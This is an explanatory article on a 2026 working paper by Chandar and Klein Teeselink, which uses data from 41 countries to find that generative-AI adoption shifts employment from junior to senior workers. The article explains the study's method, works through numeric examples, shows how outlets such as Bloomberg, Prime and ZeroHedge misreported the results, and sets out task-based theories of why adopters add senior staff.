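# The 2026 41-Country Study of AI and Junior Hiring: How It Was Received and What It Implies for Careers

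## What did the 41-country study measure and find?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Companies adopted it quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have since been trying to work out how it affects demand for different kinds of worker. Much of the worry concerns junior employees, who learn on the job and later move into senior posts. Juniors in offices do a lot of routine drafting, coding and analysis, and AI systems now do much of that work well. An employer that uses AI might want fewer juniors, or it might want more staff of every kind if AI makes the whole company more productive.

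Bharat Chandar of Stanford University and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London released *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* on 21 September 2026 as a working paper, a form in which economists circulate research before a journal publishes it. The paper uses data from 41 countries to compare parts of companies that had adopted generative AI with similar parts of companies that had not. At the adopters, junior workers' share of the workforce fell, mostly because the number of senior workers grew. "Junior" and "senior" refer to job level, not age, so a 45-year-old career changer in a trainee post is junior, and a 26-year-old team leader may be senior.

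### From exposure to adoption

Both authors had previously studied AI and jobs using a different method. Chandar, a labor economist according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Bharat Chandar*, has tracked US payroll records with two colleagues. Their August 2026 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. That figure covers an age group, so it can't be compared with figures for junior staff.

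AI exposure is the extent to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks, whether or not any employer uses it. Klein Teeselink explained the usual way of scoring it in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. Researchers identify which of an occupation's tasks AI could do in, say, half the time a person now needs, and the fraction of such tasks is the occupation's score. A company's score is the average of its employees' occupation scores.

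Scores of this kind are easy to build, but they leave out whether an employer has decided to use AI. Two accountancy firms with the same mix of staff get the same exposure score even if one bans chatbots and the other uses them in every audit. If exposed companies cut junior posts, that may be because they use AI, because they expect to, or because something else happened to similar companies at about the same time. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, listed company-level data on AI adoption and evidence from other countries among the things economists still lacked. The 41-country paper addresses both gaps.

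Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey published a similar-sounding study of 39 countries in February 2026. King's College London's summary, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), reports that job postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to automation by AI. The 41-country paper is based on adoption of AI rather than exposure to it, and its main results are about people in jobs rather than job advertisements.

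### How the authors identify AI adopters

Chandar and Klein Teeselink used a sample of 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. The data cover January 2021 to March 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). They used the postings to identify employers that had adopted AI and the employment records to track who worked for them.

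No register exists of companies that use generative AI, so the researchers infer adoption from job advertisements. If a company advertises a job that involves using generative AI, they treat that as evidence that it has adopted the technology. For instance, a bank that advertises for an analyst to build a customer-service tool on a language model has presumably decided to use language models. The dates of the advertisements also help to establish when a company started.

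The method is attractive because employers post vacancies in all 41 countries, while few researchers could assemble matching company surveys for that many. Such surveys do exist in some individual countries. For example, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used an official Danish company survey that has included questions about AI since 2022.

The method also misclassifies companies in both directions. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its whole staff but never advertises a job involving them is counted as a non-adopter. If AI has changed its staffing too, the measured gap between adopters and non-adopters is too small. Another company may be counted as an adopter because it advertises for an AI specialist, but make little use of the person it hires.

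A harder problem is that only companies that are recruiting post job advertisements, so adopters identified this way will tend to be companies that were already expanding. Simply comparing them with other companies would make AI appear responsible for growth that had other causes. Adopters identified in other ways also differ from non-adopters. Bonin and colleagues found in their survey that Danish adopters were larger than non-adopters and employed more people in exposed occupations. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied companies that took up GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that early adopters had hired more workers even before the product existed. Most of the design of the 41-country study is meant to address these pre-existing differences.

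### Foreign affiliates and the instrument

The study mainly compares foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies with comparable foreign affiliates of other companies. A foreign affiliate is a part of a multinational located outside the company's home country.

Suppose a Swedish engineering group adopts generative AI, and its Brazilian subsidiary receives the tools some time later. The subsidiary's managers may have had plans to expand or shrink, but those plans probably had little to do with the parent company's decision to adopt AI. Suppose a similar foreign group that has not adopted AI also has a subsidiary in Brazil. Both subsidiaries face the same local economy, so a later difference between their workforces is better evidence about AI's effect than a difference between two whole companies that each chose whether to adopt it.

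This approach only works if AI spreads within multinationals. *AI Diffusion Within Multinationals*, a set of slides from January 2026, provides independent evidence that it does. The slides track multinationals over the years after they first adopted AI and show it spreading across their plants. A group could still have adopted AI because it was doing well everywhere, including in Brazil. The comparison of affiliates makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

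It also limits the results to subsidiaries of multinationals. Unlike a family firm with forty employees, these subsidiaries have a parent company with money, software contracts and a personnel department. Firm size can matter a great deal. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that employment fell further below its earlier path at firms that adopted AI than at firms that didn't, and that the entire gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Estimates from multinational subsidiaries are a poor guide to employers that small.

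The comparison over time takes the form of an event study: the authors look at affected and unaffected affiliates before and after adoption. In its simplest version the calculation is

effect = (change at adopters' affiliates) − (change at comparison affiliates).

The second term removes the effect of anything that happened to all affiliates, such as a recession or the end of the pandemic. The data begin 22 months before the release of ChatGPT, so they also cover a period when generative AI can have had little influence on staffing. If the two groups of affiliates were already diverging during that period, the later gap would be much weaker evidence of an effect from AI.

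The study also uses an instrument, an outside source of variation in adoption. A good instrument makes some companies but not others more likely to adopt AI, and has no other connection with the staff they employ. Raymond and Dillon had an unusually clear one. Large companies review their software purchases on a cycle fixed well in advance, so some had a review due soon after GitHub Copilot launched and others had to wait. The timing of a review affects when a company buys Copilot, but it is hard to see why it would affect the hiring of programmers in any other way. Differences in hiring that line up with the review dates are therefore good evidence that Copilot affected hiring.

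Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe their method as an "instrumented event study". They do not name the instrument in the abstract, and the causal reading of their results depends on how sound it is. The estimate also applies only to companies that adopted AI because of the instrument. Companies that would have adopted it anyway, or would never have adopted it, might behave differently.

### The estimates

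According to Business Standard, the number of senior employees at companies adopting AI rose by 6.7%, and the number of junior employees fell by 3%. The junior share, which is the percentage of a company's workers who are junior, fell by 1.9 percentage points. A drop from 30% to 28.1%, for example, would be a fall of that size.

The newspaper gives the period as five years, which is the length of the data. Companies could not have been using the technology in its present form for that long, because by March 2026 ChatGPT had been out for only three years and four months.

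The abstract attributes the fall in the junior share primarily to growth in senior employment, and only secondarily to a fall in junior employment. It describes overall employment growth as modest and the evidence for it as "suggestive", a word economists use when an estimate points in one direction but the margin of error is too wide to be confident. Neither the abstract nor the newspaper report includes margins of error, or the exact line between junior and senior posts, so the 3% fall deserves some caution, as it could be well established or hard to tell from zero. The abstract's order of emphasis suggests that the senior growth is the firmer finding.

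Elsewhere in the paper, in a passage that Bloomberg quoted, they more boldly call AI "labor saving for junior workers and labor expanding for seniors" in exposed occupations. The abstract is again more careful. There they write that senior employment shifts toward AI-exposed occupations, while for juniors their "point estimates suggest" a shift away from them. A point estimate is the single most likely value, without the range around it, and this wording usually means that the range is wide. The claim about seniors is therefore better supported than the claim about juniors.

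Bloomberg reported that computer and mathematical roles rose by 0.8 percentage points at companies that adopted AI, although these roles are among the most exposed to it. Within them, employment shifted toward senior workers. Because the rise is given in percentage points, it probably refers to these roles' share of the workforce. In a company of 1,000 people, that would be about eight more posts.

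Bloomberg named Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK among the many places where the workforce shifted away from junior staff, so the pattern is not confined to a few rich English-speaking economies. But "junior employment losses run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies," the authors wrote. The 3% is an average over very different labour markets, and a reader in a rich, digitized country should expect a somewhat larger decline there.

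### A worked example

A hypothetical company with 300 junior and 700 senior workers can show how the two reported percentage changes would affect a single employer. No company in the study need look like this one.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Headcount | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Both changes | 291 | 747 | 1,038 | 28.0% |
| Only seniors change | 300 | 747 | 1,047 | 28.7% |
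| Only juniors change | 291 | 700 | 991 | 29.4% |

With both changes, the company has nine fewer juniors and 47 more seniors. Headcount is up 3.8%, and the junior share is down by about two percentage points, close to the study's estimate of 1.9. If the company had kept all 300 juniors, the share would still have dropped by about 1.3 points because of the added seniors. Senior growth therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall, consistent with the study's finding that the decline comes primarily from the senior side.

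The two-thirds figure hardly depends on the starting mix. For small changes, the change in the junior share is approximately

s × (1 − s) × (junior growth − senior growth),

where s is the junior share at the start. The bracket on the right is −3% minus 6.7%, or −9.7%, and seniors supply 6.7 of those 9.7 points whatever the value of s.

Headcount growth does depend on the mix, because it equals s times junior growth plus (1 − s) times senior growth. At a company where half the staff are junior, the same percentages give growth of under 2%. Where about 69% are junior, the gains and losses cancel, and above that level the company shrinks. A call centre or a large audit practice with many trainees could therefore follow the reported pattern exactly and end up with fewer people. The 3.8% in the table is not a finding of the study, which claims only modest growth.

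The numbers are also relative to comparison companies, so "falls to 291" means "has 291 where it would otherwise have had 300". Suppose the comparison affiliates expanded their junior staff from 300 to 315 over the period, while the adopter went from 300 to 306. The adopter then has about 3% fewer juniors than it would have had, although it employs more than at the start and has dismissed none. In a slump, the comparison affiliates might have gone from 300 to 270 and the adopter from 300 to 262. The estimate is again a fall of about 3%, but the adopter now has 38 fewer junior posts than at the start, eight of them because of AI.

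### Employment, hiring and promotion

All the main estimates concern employment, the number of people in post, rather than hiring, the number a company takes on in a given period. The two can change quite differently. Raymond and Dillon found that after one year GitHub Copilot had reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29%, with no effect on overall technical headcount or on separations, meaning departures of every kind. If a company with 1,000 technical staff normally hires 40 a quarter, a 29% cut means about 12 fewer hires. Applicants lose more than a quarter of the openings, but the reduction equals only 1.2% of the staff, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in headcount.

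A 3% fall in junior employment could accordingly go with a much larger fall in junior hiring. It could also go with no fall in hiring at all, because people leave the junior group in more than one way:

juniors now = juniors before + junior hires − junior exits − promotions

seniors now = seniors before + senior hires − senior exits + promotions

A promotion moves one person from the junior count to the senior count, so the junior share falls although nobody has joined or left the company. A change of job title has the same effect on the records, even if the work stays the same.

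The company that ends up with 291 juniors and 747 seniors could have recruited nine fewer beginners than it otherwise would have and 47 more experienced people from outside. Or it could have promoted 47 more of its own juniors and hired 38 more beginners to fill part of the gap (300 − 47 + 38 = 291). Newcomers have slightly fewer openings in the first case, but in the second they have more, and juniors are promoted faster. The employment totals, the junior share and the growth in headcount are the same in both cases, so none of the estimates reported above show which one happened.

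Deciding between them requires separate counts of hires, exits and promotions, which neither the abstract nor Bloomberg's report gives. Records of individual careers make such counts possible in principle. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger separated the three in an earlier paper on generative AI and seniority, which the economics blog post *Generative AI and seniority-biased technological change* (2025) describes. Until there are comparable figures for the 41 countries, the 3% describes how many junior posts are filled at AI adopters, and we can't tell from it how many beginners they hired.

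## How did Bloomberg and other outlets report it?

Saijel Kishan of Bloomberg reported on the study on 21 September 2026, the day Chandar and Klein Teeselink released it. Business Standard in India reprinted the article within hours, and outlets elsewhere retold it. Kishan had to fit a technical paper into seven short paragraphs. Some of the shortening changed the meaning of the result, and the retellings changed it further.

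### Kishan's article

The Business Standard version of the article opens with the total number of jobs. Kishan wrote that companies using AI "are adding more jobs than those that aren't", but that the gains "sharply favor" senior employees. The second paragraph gives the main numbers: the 6.7% rise in senior staff, the 3% fall in junior staff and the 1.9-point fall in the junior share. The article then quotes two sentences from the paper and reports the size of the dataset and the growth in computer and mathematical roles. The last two paragraphs cover other AI news.

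*How Does AI Change Labor Demand* presents its results in a different order. Its abstract begins with the fall in the junior share, then explains that this comes mainly from senior growth, and only then mentions growth in total employment, which it calls modest and supported by "suggestive" evidence. Kishan therefore led with one of the paper's least certain findings. The choice is understandable, since growth at AI adopters is more surprising than another report of lost jobs. But anyone who read only the first line saw a weakly supported claim stated as fact.

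Everything in the article about the study comes from the paper, including the authors' quoted remarks. Kishan quotes no outside economist or employer. Same-day reports on working papers often rely on the paper alone. Readers get no independent opinion of the method, and they can hardly form their own, because Kishan does not explain how the researchers decided which companies use AI or what they compared those companies with.

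Kishan also left out the theoretical half of the paper, in which Chandar and Klein Teeselink model AI's effect on a whole company's productivity separately from its effect on particular workers' tasks. They used this model to interpret the numbers. Without it, readers of the article saw a pattern but no explanation for it, and anyone who retold the story could add their own.

### The reprint and the Russian version

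Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, ran a syndicated copy of Bloomberg's article. Bloomberg sells its articles to other publications, which reprint the text under their own headlines. Business Standard credited both Bloomberg and Kishan and did no reporting of its own, so people who read both versions saw only one account of the finding.

The headline was new, however: "AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles". The causal word "driving" isn't unreasonable for the shift from junior to senior staff, since the authors make a causal argument about that shift. But the headline applies it to hiring as a whole, for which the authors offer only suggestive evidence, and that evidence is about employment rather than hiring. Below the headline, Business Standard ran a photograph of people at a job fair in New York State, which strengthens the impression that the study counted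 new hires.

Two hours after the Indian reprint, the Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) published *Bloomberg рассказал о преимуществах и недостатках внедрения ИИ в компании* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg article. The headline means roughly "Bloomberg on the advantages and disadvantages of adopting AI in companies". Prime names Bloomberg as its source, and every figure in the summary also appears in Kishan's article, so the summary is not a separate reading of the paper.

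Prime copied the numbers correctly, including the unit of the 1.9-point fall, but misdescribed the groups they refer to. It changed Kishan's "employees in senior positions" to people in leadership positions, which would exclude an experienced engineer or lawyer who manages nobody. It also changed junior staff to "young specialists". Its opening sentence said that *starshie* employees gain while young ones lose. The Russian word can mean "senior" or "older", and next to "young" it reads naturally as "older". This made a study of job levels read like one about age, which would wrongly put a 45-year-old trainee in the group that gains.

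Prime made a less visible change to the claim about Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK. Kishan wrote that a "shift away from lower-level workers" occurred in those countries, directly after giving the fall in the junior share. Prime wrote that the *number* of lower-level staff tended to fall there. A company's junior share can drop while its junior headcount rises. If a company with 300 juniors and 700 seniors grows to 306 juniors and 784 seniors, it has six more juniors, but their share falls 1.9 points, from 30% to 28.1%. Kishan's sentence doesn't rule out something like this in one or more of the three countries.

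The most serious error is in a direct quotation. The paper reports that "junior employment losses" are somewhat deeper in richer, more digitized economies. Prime's Russian translation refers instead to a reduction in the number of beginners *hired*. Readers have no reason to doubt a direct quotation, but the researchers did not make this claim about hiring in the sentence Prime was translating.

### From the abstract to the news

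The table follows six elements of the result from the authors' abstract to Kishan's article and on to Prime.

| | Authors' abstract | Kishan | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total jobs | "Suggestive evidence" of modest growth | Adopters are "adding more jobs" | Adoption helps create new jobs |
| Who gains | Senior workers | Senior employees | People in leadership positions |
| Who loses | Junior workers, to a lesser degree | Junior workers | Young specialists |
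| Which companies | Foreign affiliates of AI adopters | Companies using AI | Companies using AI |
| Compared with | Similar affiliates of other companies | Non-adopters, then "over five years" | Non-adopters, then over five years |
| What was counted | Employment | Employment, once called "hiring" | Employment, called hiring in a quotation |

Kishan's article mostly shortens the findings on seniors and juniors fairly. It gives both percentages, puts the larger one first and describes the result as gains that favour seniors, which matches the authors' account. But "rose by 6.7%" and "declined 3%" look equally certain, although the authors emphasize the senior growth and are more tentative about juniors. The authors are partly responsible for this, since the article also quotes their flat statement that AI is "labor saving for junior workers". Repeating the 3% without the 6.7% would be a real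 distortion, even if every word were accurate, because readers would think that the junior share fell mainly through companies cutting junior posts.

"Adding more jobs" changes the meaning because it drops the paper's caution and makes a relative result sound absolute. An affiliate that cuts fewer posts than its comparison group also counts as a gain, even though it is not adding jobs. Prime goes further by dropping the comparison from its opening sentence, which states that AI adoption helps create jobs.

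The phrase "over five years" causes a similar problem because it can make 6.7% sound like the growth in senior staff at adopters between 2021 and 2026. That would be only about 1.3% a year, which would hardly support an article about companies adding jobs. An unremarkable 2% a year would add up to 10.4% over five years. The figure is much more substantial as a gap between adopters' affiliates and otherwise similar affiliates, since it comes on top of whatever growth the comparison group had.

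The same phrase also makes the change look gradual. A 3% decline over five years is 0.6% a year, slow enough for a careers adviser to ignore. But the effect can only begin once a company adopts AI, and many companies in the data must have done so well after January 2021. If the whole gap opened within two years of adoption, juniors at those companies fell behind by 1.5% a year, two and a half times as fast.

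Kishan's phrase "companies using artificial intelligence" is reasonable shorthand for general readers, who may not know what a foreign affiliate is, but it could mislead someone applying the result to a particular employer. A Brazilian reader would naturally think of Brazilian companies. If the country results come from the same comparison as the main ones, they describe local subsidiaries of foreign groups, so the British result would exclude the London operations of a bank headquartered in London. Kishan could have prevented this misunderstanding by adding that the study looked at the overseas operations of multinationals.

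The word "hiring" appears only once in the body of the article, where Kishan writes that "overall hiring increased". Business reporters often use the word loosely to mean growth in staff, and the surrounding sentences are about numbers of employees. But a job seeker reading the headline in Business Standard would take it literally and picture companies recruiting experienced people from outside while turning beginners away. The employment figures are equally consistent with companies promoting juniors quickly.

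Kishan could have made the opening sentence more exact without making it longer, by writing that foreign subsidiaries of companies that adopt AI end up with more senior staff than similar subsidiaries of other companies, and perhaps slightly fewer juniors. That would have been less striking, because it leaves out the growth in jobs and the sharp contrast between winners and losers.

### How 1.9 points became 1.9%

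The US financial website ZeroHedge changed the wording and gave the fall in the junior share as 1.9% instead of 1.9 percentage points. Its headline was about jobs for people who already have them.

Take a company where 30% of staff are junior. A fall of 1.9 percentage points brings the share to 28.1%. A fall of 1.9% brings it to only 29.4%, because 1.9% of 30 is about 0.6. In a workforce that stays at 1,000, the first is a loss of 19 junior posts and the second a loss of about six. The size of the error depends on the starting share:

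correct fall in per cent = 1.9 ÷ starting share,

with the share written as a fraction. At 30% the correct figure is about 6.3%, more than three times ZeroHedge's. If half the staff are junior it is 3.8%, twice as large, and if a fifth are junior it is 9.5%, five times as large.

The mistaken figure is also inconsistent with the rest of the story, so readers could have caught the error without opening the paper. If the number of juniors falls by 3% while their share of the workforce falls by only 1.9%, the workforce must have shrunk by about 1% (0.97 ÷ 0.981 ≈ 0.989), yet adopters were reported to be growing. With the correct unit, percentage points, and a starting share of 30%, the same calculation gives growth of about 3.6%.

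ZeroHedge's number understates the change, but its headline makes the situation sound worse for people without jobs than the evidence supports. Chandar and Klein Teeselink sorted workers by job level, not by whether they already had a job. Junior employees who already have jobs are in the group that shrank, while an unemployed accountant with fifteen years' experience is in the group for which demand grew. The headline would be right if companies filled their new senior posts entirely from within and stopped recruiting beginners, but the employment estimates do not show whether they did.

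### Jobs created or beginners shut out

The outlets reported the same few facts with slightly different emphasis. Kishan described growth that was unevenly distributed, using all three main figures. Business Standard's headline stressed the growth and presented the weakness at junior level as a qualification. Prime's headline was about advantages and disadvantages for companies, but its first sentence was about older workers winning and younger ones losing. ZeroHedge contrasted people who have jobs with people who don't. The study itself divided workers by job level within a company. This division is the hardest to put in a headline, because most readers think of themselves as young or old, employed or looking for work.

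Part of Kishan's article encouraged readers to see the study as being about age. Near the end, Kishan cited the 19% shortfall that Chandar and his Stanford colleagues had reported in August for 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs. The sentence is accurate, and the connection is natural because Chandar worked on both papers. But a reader who has just learned that junior employment fell by 3% may take the 19% for a more recent or more dramatic measurement of the same thing. The 19% covers an age group, not a job level, so comparing the two figures can't show that AI does more damage in the United States than elsewhere. Kishan then mentioned a Pew Research Center report on young Americans' growing worry about losing jobs to AI, which again moved the subject from junior staff to young people.

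Twelve days after Kishan's article appeared, Aiyar (2026), in the New Indian Express column *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, cited the 19% figure as evidence about entry-level work but did not discuss the 41-country study. Aiyar gave a much darker account, arguing that AI takes over tasks first, then companies freeze hiring, and finally they cut staff.

Aiyar supported this with examples. AI agents at the Indian companies LimeChat and Haptik handle 95% of customer queries and have cut staffing by four-fifths, he wrote, while the software company Salesforce has cut more than 4,000 jobs. These cases show that AI can replace a large part of a customer-service team, but not what happens at a typical company that adopts AI. A columnist looking for job cuts will pick companies that made them, and a company that added ten senior analysts is unlikely to make the news. Chandar and Klein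 Teeselink's comparison of many affiliates is better suited to that question, and it tentatively suggests modest growth in total staff.

Aiyar also asked seven AI chatbots to map the occupations that AI would eliminate, change or create. All seven put bookkeepers, paralegals and junior coders among those at greatest risk. Their agreement is weak evidence, since they learned from much the same published writing and none had observed a labour market. Aiyar noted that they scored the jobs that AI removes "to the decimal", but none estimated how many it would create. Their answers therefore omit the kind of gain that the 41-country study found, the growth in senior posts.

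Kishan ended by noting that warnings from AI executives and employees about the danger of AI models to humans had overshadowed concern about job losses that month. Prime omitted the Stanford finding and the Pew report, and closed with an example of those warnings. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development of more powerful models on safety grounds, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him. This example is the only information in Prime's summary that does not come from Kishan's article, and it does not concern junior staff.

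## Why would a company that adopts AI add senior staff but not junior staff?

The newspaper reports left out the paper's explanation. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink split the change in a company's demand for each type of worker into two parts. One part is common to the whole company. If AI makes the company more productive, the company can cut prices or improve what it sells, win more customers and need more staff of every kind. The other part varies by type of worker, depending on whether AI leaves them with fewer tasks or more.

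### A company-wide gain and a change in tasks

In its simplest form, the model is

growth in demand for a type of worker = company-wide productivity effect + change in that type's task content.

The term "task content" comes from earlier work on industrial automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that companies divide between people and machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (displacement). New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines (reinstatement). They use this idea to explain slow growth in US employment over three decades. Chandar and Klein Teeselink apply it within companies, where one group of workers can lose tasks while another gains them.

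The invented figures below show how the two parts could produce the reported changes in employment. Only the last column comes from the study.

| | Productivity effect | Change in tasks | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | +4% | +2.7% | +6.7% |
| Juniors | +4% | −7% | −3% |

AI removes 7% of the demand for juniors at this company, and the company's growth restores four percentage points of that. If the productivity effect were 8%, junior employment would rise by 1%, even though AI would have taken over just as much junior work. So a company's junior headcount can grow even when AI has taken over some of its junior work.

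Many other splits between the productivity effect and task changes fit the same employment figures. Because the productivity effect is the same for both groups, the 9.7-point gap between them comes entirely from tasks and doesn't show how large the productivity effect is. If that effect were 1%, the task changes would be +5.7% for seniors and −4% for juniors. To learn its size, researchers could look at employees whose tasks AI hardly affects, such as maintenance staff. If their numbers grow more at adopters than at comparison companies, the most likely reason is that the whole company is growing.

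In their decomposition, Chandar and Klein Teeselink found "suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains", but the abstract does not quantify them. If the gains are small, most of the growth in senior staff has to come from seniors having more to do, rather than from the company needing more of everyone.

An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), also found both losses and gains. AI reduced demand in exposed occupations, but productivity gains led adopters to hire more workers, so the overall effect on employment was modest. The paper also found that demand fell less when AI's abilities were concentrated in a few of a job's tasks. Suppose AI can do two of one analyst's ten tasks completely, and a fifth of every task in another analyst's job. Average exposure is the same, but the first analyst can easily put the time saved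 into the other eight tasks.

### How the split could look in software development

The authors claim that AI saves junior labour and expands senior labour in exposed occupations. Software development is a good example. A junior developer typically fixes small bugs, writes tests and codes routine functions to someone else's specification. A senior developer decides how the parts of a system should fit together, divides the work into pieces and reviews other people's code before it goes live.

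An AI coding agent, a program that can carry out a multi-step coding job from a written request, does many of a junior developer's tasks. Someone still has to write the request and check the result, and there is more code to check because it is now quick to produce. The company therefore needs fewer hours of routine coding and more hours of design and review.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies. It found that coding assistants and agents both made developers more productive at coding, but output and employment did not change to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Senior developers usually do the reviewing, which suggests that the extra work falls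 on them, but these results cover software teams as a whole.

The bottleneck could also help explain why productivity gains at AI adopters are only modest. If a team writes code twice as fast but reviews it no faster, it won't release twice as much software, but it may want another experienced reviewer.

### Why helping beginners may not mean hiring them

Many experiments on AI at work have found that it helps the least experienced workers most, which seems to contradict all this. In customer support, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices. If a beginner with AI can do nearly as well as a veteran for much lower pay, companies ought to want more beginners.

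One reason for caution is that the experiments mostly cover simple work. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) concluded that novices tend to benefit more on simple tasks, but that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. The evidence that beginners benefit more is therefore strongest for the work a company is most likely to hand over to AI altogether.

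Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) offer a fuller answer in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. In a typical experiment, everyone does the same task and some people have AI to help them. The researchers fix who does what, so nobody can lose the task to AI, whereas a company can give a worker's task to AI.

Their theoretical framework arranges a company's tasks from the simplest to the most complex. Seniors are increasingly better than juniors as the tasks get harder, so there is a dividing line: juniors are the cheaper choice for everything below it and seniors for everything above. AI then takes over the simplest tasks completely and makes people faster at the rest. In keeping with the experiments, it speeds up juniors at least as much as seniors. The change in demand for juniors is the sum of

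- displacement, the junior work lost because AI does it;
- productivity, the change in how many juniors the company needs for the tasks they keep;
- reallocation, the work juniors take over from seniors because AI has made them relatively better at it.

A hypothetical company with 100 tasks, each occupying one person, shows how these effects add up. Juniors do the 40 simplest tasks and seniors do the other 60. AI takes over ten junior tasks, makes juniors 25% more productive and makes seniors 10% more productive. The dividing line between junior and senior work also moves, so juniors take over five senior tasks. For simplicity, each of these five is assumed to need as much junior labour as any other task.

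| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 60 |
| Tasks lost to AI | −10 | 0 |
| Faster work | −6 | −5 |
| Tasks moved from seniors to juniors | +4 | −5 |
| After AI, with the same output | 28 | 50 |
| After AI, with output up 28% | 36 | 64 |

In this company, as in the experiments, AI has helped juniors more than seniors. Juniors have still lost 16 of their 40 jobs, while output has stayed the same. The 30 tasks they kept now need only 24 people (30 ÷ 1.25). To get all 16 jobs back, they would have to take over 20 senior tasks, a third of everything the seniors did.

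The example assumes that the company needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A software release, for instance, needs a certain amount of code, testing and documentation, and faster testing doesn't make anyone want five times as many tests. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for other cases. Their formula for the labour needed on a task that juniors keep is

labour after ÷ labour before = ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1).

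Here δ is the productivity gain for juniors, and σ measures how easily the company can do more of one task in place of another. ρ is at most one and reflects the company's shift toward tasks that AI has made cheaper. If the company needs tasks in fixed proportions, σ is close to zero and ρ is close to one, so a 25% productivity gain reduces demand for junior labour to about 80% of its earlier level. If σ is one, the juniors' own gain cancels out and only ρ reduces demand. If σ is two, demand is 1.25 × ρ times its earlier level. That multiple could be above or below one, so the company might want more junior labour on those tasks because it has become so productive.

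Hosseini and Lichtinger's "productivity effect" differs from the one in the 41-country paper. They hold the company's output fixed, so higher productivity usually means fewer workers. Chandar and Klein Teeselink look at its effect on the whole company, which can grow and hire. For example, if productivity rises by 2% and output stays the same, the company needs about 2% fewer workers, but if lower prices raise its sales by 6%, it needs about 4% more.

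Because of this difference, the framework can explain well why junior employment would fall, but with output fixed and tasks that are hard to substitute, it can't explain why senior employment would rise. In the example, the company has to produce 28% more for senior employment to rise 6.7%, and junior employment is still down about 10%. With smaller productivity gains, output would need to grow less, but still by at least 6.7%. That is a lot of growth to expect from "modest" productivity gains unless customers respond strongly to lower prices. New senior tasks, such as checking AI's work, would make the 41-country result easier to explain. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that rising senior employment may reflect higher output or changes in wages, which their framework leaves out.

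They also make the simplifying assumption that AI automates only junior tasks. If it automated some senior tasks too, juniors would still be hit harder as long as most of the automated tasks were theirs, but it isn't obvious that most would be. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements and found that senior jobs were on average more exposed to AI than junior ones. Their score counts any task that AI can speed up substantially, including tasks that a senior employee would keep and finish sooner, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that AI replaces the person. Still, we can't assume that seniors are safe because their work is complex.

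A larger shift of tasks from seniors to juniors would also change the outcome. In a model by Althoff and Reichardt, AI simplifies work so that people with different levels of skill can compete for the same jobs, and wage inequality falls substantially. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a brief from the United Nations' International Labour Organization, reports that in some settings AI does let less experienced workers perform tasks once reserved for specialists. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for such a shift in the job advertisements of US companies that had adopted AI. AI-exposed tasks became less common in junior advertisements, as would be expected if AI were displacing junior work, but they found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior jobs.

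### What German managers said they would do

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, dated 26 November, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers directly to choose between junior and senior staff. They give four separate reasons why AI might reduce demand for junior workers.

| Explanation | What happens at the company | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Juniors with AI get more done, so the company needs fewer of them | Less demand for juniors on simple and complex tasks alike |
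| Task substitution | AI does the simple tasks that juniors usually do | Less demand mainly where the tasks are simple |
| "Seniorisation" | The company gives junior posts harder work | More demand for juniors who already have skills expected of seniors |
| Senior–AI complementarity | Seniors delegate to AI instead of to juniors, and check the results | More human checking of complex work, and more demand for seniors |

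To find out how much the type of task matters, Rost and Stephany added an experiment to a regular survey of German companies in mid-2026. They received usable answers from 1,435 companies in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes technology, media and professional services. They asked all the managers to imagine that their company had a long-term need for extra capacity in work typically done by entry-level staff. For 730 managers, chosen at random, the work was standardised and clearly structured, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. For the other 705, it required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, as in preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

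The average for standardised work was 3.2, slightly on the side of using AI. Complex work lowered the score by 0.54 points, enough to put it on the side of hiring. Managers with complex work in mind also rated human checks of AI's output as more important, but only by 0.15 points. That rating was already 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work, so it had little room to rise.

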